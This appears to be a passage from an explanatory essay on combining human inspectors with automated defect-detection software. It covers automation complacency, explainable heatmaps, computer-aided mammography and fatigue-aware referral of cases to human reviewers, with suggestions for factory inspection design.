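A factory should therefore work out the prevalence of defects in each person's pile before it divides the work. If it has to refer 4,000 items, it could add about 340 probes, which would raise the prevalence to 10% and add 28 minutes of checking.

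### Leaving the hard cases to people

Optimists think machines should do the routine checking and people should judge the ambiguous cases. As early as 1993, *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* used a signal-detection model to compare ways of combining people and machines.

Sapoutzoglou and colleagues designed their system for Philips shavers on this principle. One program, trained on 50 good shavers, measures how far each new shaver departs from normal and accepts it if the difference is below a threshold. The rest go to a classifier that identifies the defect and estimates how uncertain that identification is. A person reviews only the uncertain cases. The software takes about a second or less per picture.

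The main theories of fading attention all give some reason to expect automated inspection to help a reviewer stay attentive, because she makes fewer decisions, sees more varied cases and finds defects more often. Removing the obvious defects may also keep her from ending her searches too soon.

All of this depends on the software sending her the right items. If the first program accepts a shaver with a new kind of defect, no person ever sees it. The uncertainty estimates can also mislead. When the classifier sorted 16 pictures into fingerprints and smudges, one measure of its uncertainty was zero. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues think this resulted from their method and the tiny test rather than real certainty. They have not yet tested the complete system or any reviewers.

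*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* describes a realistic test in 2021 with 48 workers at the Siemens factory in Switzerland, who had an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defective boards. Software gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could be wrong. One group saw only the score, while the other also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the board that the software marked as possibly defective.

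| | Defects found | Good boards rejected | Software errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 92.9% | 1.7% | |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% | 4.8% | 86.4% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% | 96.9% |

(The middle column follows from the detection rates and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of defective and good boards that a person judges correctly.)

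Workers who saw only the score did worse than the software alone. They missed about 5 of the 28 defects on average, while the software missed 2, so they must have approved at least 3 boards that it had rightly flagged. They seem to have trusted it too little. A worker with a heatmap could look at the coloured spot and see that a component was missing. By the formula for d′, the heatmap raised d′ from about 2.6 to about 4.1, so it made workers better at telling good boards from bad, whereas most other remedies only make people more willing to report a defect. The heatmap did not slow anyone down.

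This is good evidence that explaining a machine's verdicts helps, but weaker evidence that machines keep people attentive. Nobody worked without the software, so the experiment cannot show how much the software helped. It was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards, so the figures for corrected errors rest on those 5. Fourteen percent of the boards were defective, and nobody worked longer than 35 minutes. The researchers also excluded two workers who had approved every board. That is reasonable in a study of heatmaps, but a factory that wants to know whether people stay attentive would have to count them.

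The workers also had more reason to trust the software than they would on a real line, because about nine in ten of its flags were correct. If 1% of boards were defective and the software's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 266 boards in 10,000, and only 93 of those, about one in three, would be defective. Some of these workers dismissed flags even though most were correct, and people often start to ignore alarms that are usually false.

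The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw a heatmap and those who saw only the software's score both found 90.4% of the lesions. The heatmap reduced false alarms from about 32% of the healthy X-rays to 23%, but radiologists who had it corrected slightly fewer of the software's errors (51%, against 58%). A heatmap makes it easy to check a spot the software has picked out and is less help with a lesion the software has overlooked.

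### When the machine is usually right

Pessimists worry that people who supervise a reliable machine may stop properly checking the items it passes, a problem known as automation complacency.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's gauges for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The share of faults the software detected stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were catching far fewer of the faults the software missed than people in the other group.

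*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report, gives more detail on an experiment with the same design. The researchers tested 24 adults, whom they had warned that the software was imperfect. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The software caught 14 of them at its more reliable setting and 9 at its less reliable one. When it caught a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted.

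People whose software alternated between the two settings were soon catching over 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software stayed on one setting caught few. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped working altogether. The people who had used a single setting then improved, but still did worse than the others.

When the software's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether that reliability was high or low. People who had to catch seven faults every ten minutes did about as badly as people who had to catch two. This fits poorly with the view that people simply adapt to how often they are needed, since seven faults should have kept them more alert than two. The researchers suggest that people form an opinion of a machine early on and stop questioning it if it always behaves in the same way. But the study had only 24 participants, so it could easily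 have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

People also seem to become complacent only when they have other work to do. When people in the 1993 study had only the gauges to watch, they caught the software's misses very efficiently, however reliable the software was. In a jar factory, the person most at risk would be an operator who runs the packing machine while monitoring an inspection camera. A reviewer who only judges flagged jars has less opportunity to become complacent. The finding is less reassuring for someone who rechecks unflagged jars, because she would encounter a defect only once in 1,940 jars, while the gauges needed attention at least every five minutes or so.

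Factory machines may encourage complacency because they tend to perform consistently for long periods. When dust settles on a lens or the light changes, errors increase, but people may have stopped looking for them by then. Very high reliability could make this worse. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, people whose systems fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure.

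To keep operators alert without making its camera erratic, a factory could occasionally leave a known defect unflagged, vary how often it does so, and record whether the operator catches it. This would check how well operators catch defects that the machine misses. The simulator experiments suggest that this approach might help, but they did not test it.

### Rare targets that the computer does not mark

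Hospitals have long used software that draws a box around suspicious areas of a mammogram. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested whether people rely on these boxes too much when cancers are rare. A correct box helps people find the cancer. But if the software leaves a cancer unmarked or puts the box in the wrong place, people miss more cancers than they do without the software.

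*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes software that can alert airport screeners to possible explosives in cabin baggage. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* presents a model of how people end a search. The model predicts that screeners will stop searching a harmless bag sooner when they have the software's recommendation. If the software has missed a threat, stopping sooner makes the screener more likely to miss it too.

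Some of this reliance is reasonable. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, students searched 1,000 mammograms at a time, of which 100 contained a cancer. The software marked the right place in 60 of those, marked the wrong place in 20, and left 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy mammograms. Cancer was therefore present in 26% of marked images and 2.9% of unmarked ones. A person with a d′ of 3 who adapted fully to these two rates would miss 12% of the cancers in marked images and 37% of those in unmarked images. She would miss more in unmarked images because she was minimizing her total errors, not because she was complacent.

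An experimenter could test whether people go beyond this by comparing unmarked images with images that people search unaided at the same 2.9% prevalence. Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested it less directly in *The message matters*. They replaced the boxes with written messages beside the image, so no bright mark could draw people's eyes away from the rest of the picture. Across four experiments, 152 students each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy images.

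In two of the experiments, a message appeared only on flagged images. In the other two, every image had a message, and the unflagged images were labeled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The prevalence of cancer among unflagged images was 5.3% in both designs, but people missed more cancers and relied more on the software's classification when every image had a message. Adaptation to prevalence cannot easily explain this difference, so the reassuring messages probably caused some of the additional misses.

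One odd result weakens the comparison. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on flagged images, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Their advice is still easy to follow. The arrangement with the fewest misses showed a definite warning on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. A factory screen could likewise show a definite warning on suspicious jars and no green tick on jars the machine passes.

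Patterson and Kunar cite a large study by Lehman and others in which the older marking software did not improve breast screening. Kunar points out that developers usually test such software on sets of images with many cancers, where people search differently. A factory that tests an inspection aid on trays full of defects could make the same mistake.

Newer systems have done better as independent readers. In work by Ng and others that Patterson and Kunar describe, the software assesses each mammogram independently, and another person settles any disagreement between its result and the human reader's. This performed about as well as two human readers, and sometimes better. The human reader cannot rely on the software's result if she does not see it.

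The same arrangement would be expensive in a factory. Suppose one inspector checks all 10,000 items without seeing the machine's 300 flags, and a colleague checks the items on which the inspector and the machine disagree. If their errors are unrelated, the colleague receives about 267 items, of which 51 are defective. This prevalence of 19% should keep the colleague attentive. But the first inspector spends nearly 14 hours checking items and finds only two or three defects that the machine missed.

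### Designs that keep people checking

One way to preserve independent judgement is to have reviewers answer before they see the machine's result. Kunar tested this with 20 students. They missed 29% of the cancers when the machine's boxes appeared together with the mammogram, and 21% when they answered first, then saw any boxes and answered again. There was no reliable change in false alarms.

The improvement came when a cancer was present but the software's box was in the wrong place. For cancers the software had left unmarked, the difference was too small to be reliable. Students even missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. As Kunar acknowledges, participants only had to say whether there was a cancer, so someone who took the wrong spot for a cancer still scored a hit. This matters a great deal in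 a hospital but less in a factory, where rejecting a cracked jar for the wrong reason still keeps it from the customer.

People may also search less carefully the first time if they know that help is coming. Kunar describes an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and others in which people looked at less of the image before seeing the software's marks than when they had no software. Kunar thinks her own results count against this worry, but she compared answering first with seeing the boxes from the start, not with working unaided. People may therefore still have searched less carefully than they would have alone. A factory could check by recording inspectors' first answers and comparing them with answers from sessions without a machine.

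In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose to see the software's marks after answering, and did so for only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but they also raised far fewer false alarms.

Warnings have a limited effect too. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that strong warnings about the software's errors reduced false alarms, but reduced misses only when cancers were common. Parasuraman's participants became complacent even though they knew that the software was imperfect.

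Varied work may help if the tasks alternate. In another experiment in the 1992 report, software ran one of three simulator tasks for ten minutes, and then people resumed it. They did somewhat better at the other tasks while they had help, although the benefit faded with practice. They did not become reliably worse at the task they resumed, but with six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small loss. While the software was in control, people noticed at most half of the irregularities deliberately introduced into its work. This suggests having a reviewer inspect some trays entirely by herself every hour, rather than supervise the machine while doing something else.

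Regular practice might also preserve skill. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) warn that automation can leave workers disengaged and less able to question a machine's decisions. After two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers, they proposed a system in which software monitors production continuously. People examine individual results when alerted or when they choose to, correct the labels and record what they learned. The researchers have not yet tested whether this keeps people engaged. Kunar's students seldom asked for help when it was optional, so a factory should be wary of relying on voluntary spot checks and could schedule them instead.

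Software could also account for how many cases a reviewer has already judged. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* described one such method, FALCON, in April 2026. For each picture, the software either decides the case or refers it to the reviewer. Training rewards it for every correct final answer and penalises it for referring too many or too few cases for the agreed division of work. The software learns to refer cases where the reviewer is likely to do better than it would, and to rely on her less as she tires.

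The researchers tested FALCON on four collections of pictures, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. Its accuracy, averaged over every possible division of the work, was about one to three percentage points higher than the best rival method's.

All the reviewers were simulated, even in a test that used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose detection had fallen from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. When the simulated person stayed accurate throughout, dividing the work had no clear advantage over giving it all to either the person or the machine. This matters because the study of a million English mammograms found little or no decline over 200 women. The simulation also leaves out recovery within a session, so it cannot show when a break would be better than fewer referrals.

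The simulation also assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on how many cases she has judged, and that she makes errors at random. A real reviewer's accuracy also depends on how common defects are among the cases she sees. If the software handled the most likely defects itself late in the session, a smaller share of the cases it referred would be defective, and she might start to miss more of the defects that remained. A factory could test the method by giving two groups of reviewers the same number of referrals with the same share of defects, one group on FALCON's schedule and the other at a steady rate. Both sets would include known defects so that the factory could count the misses.
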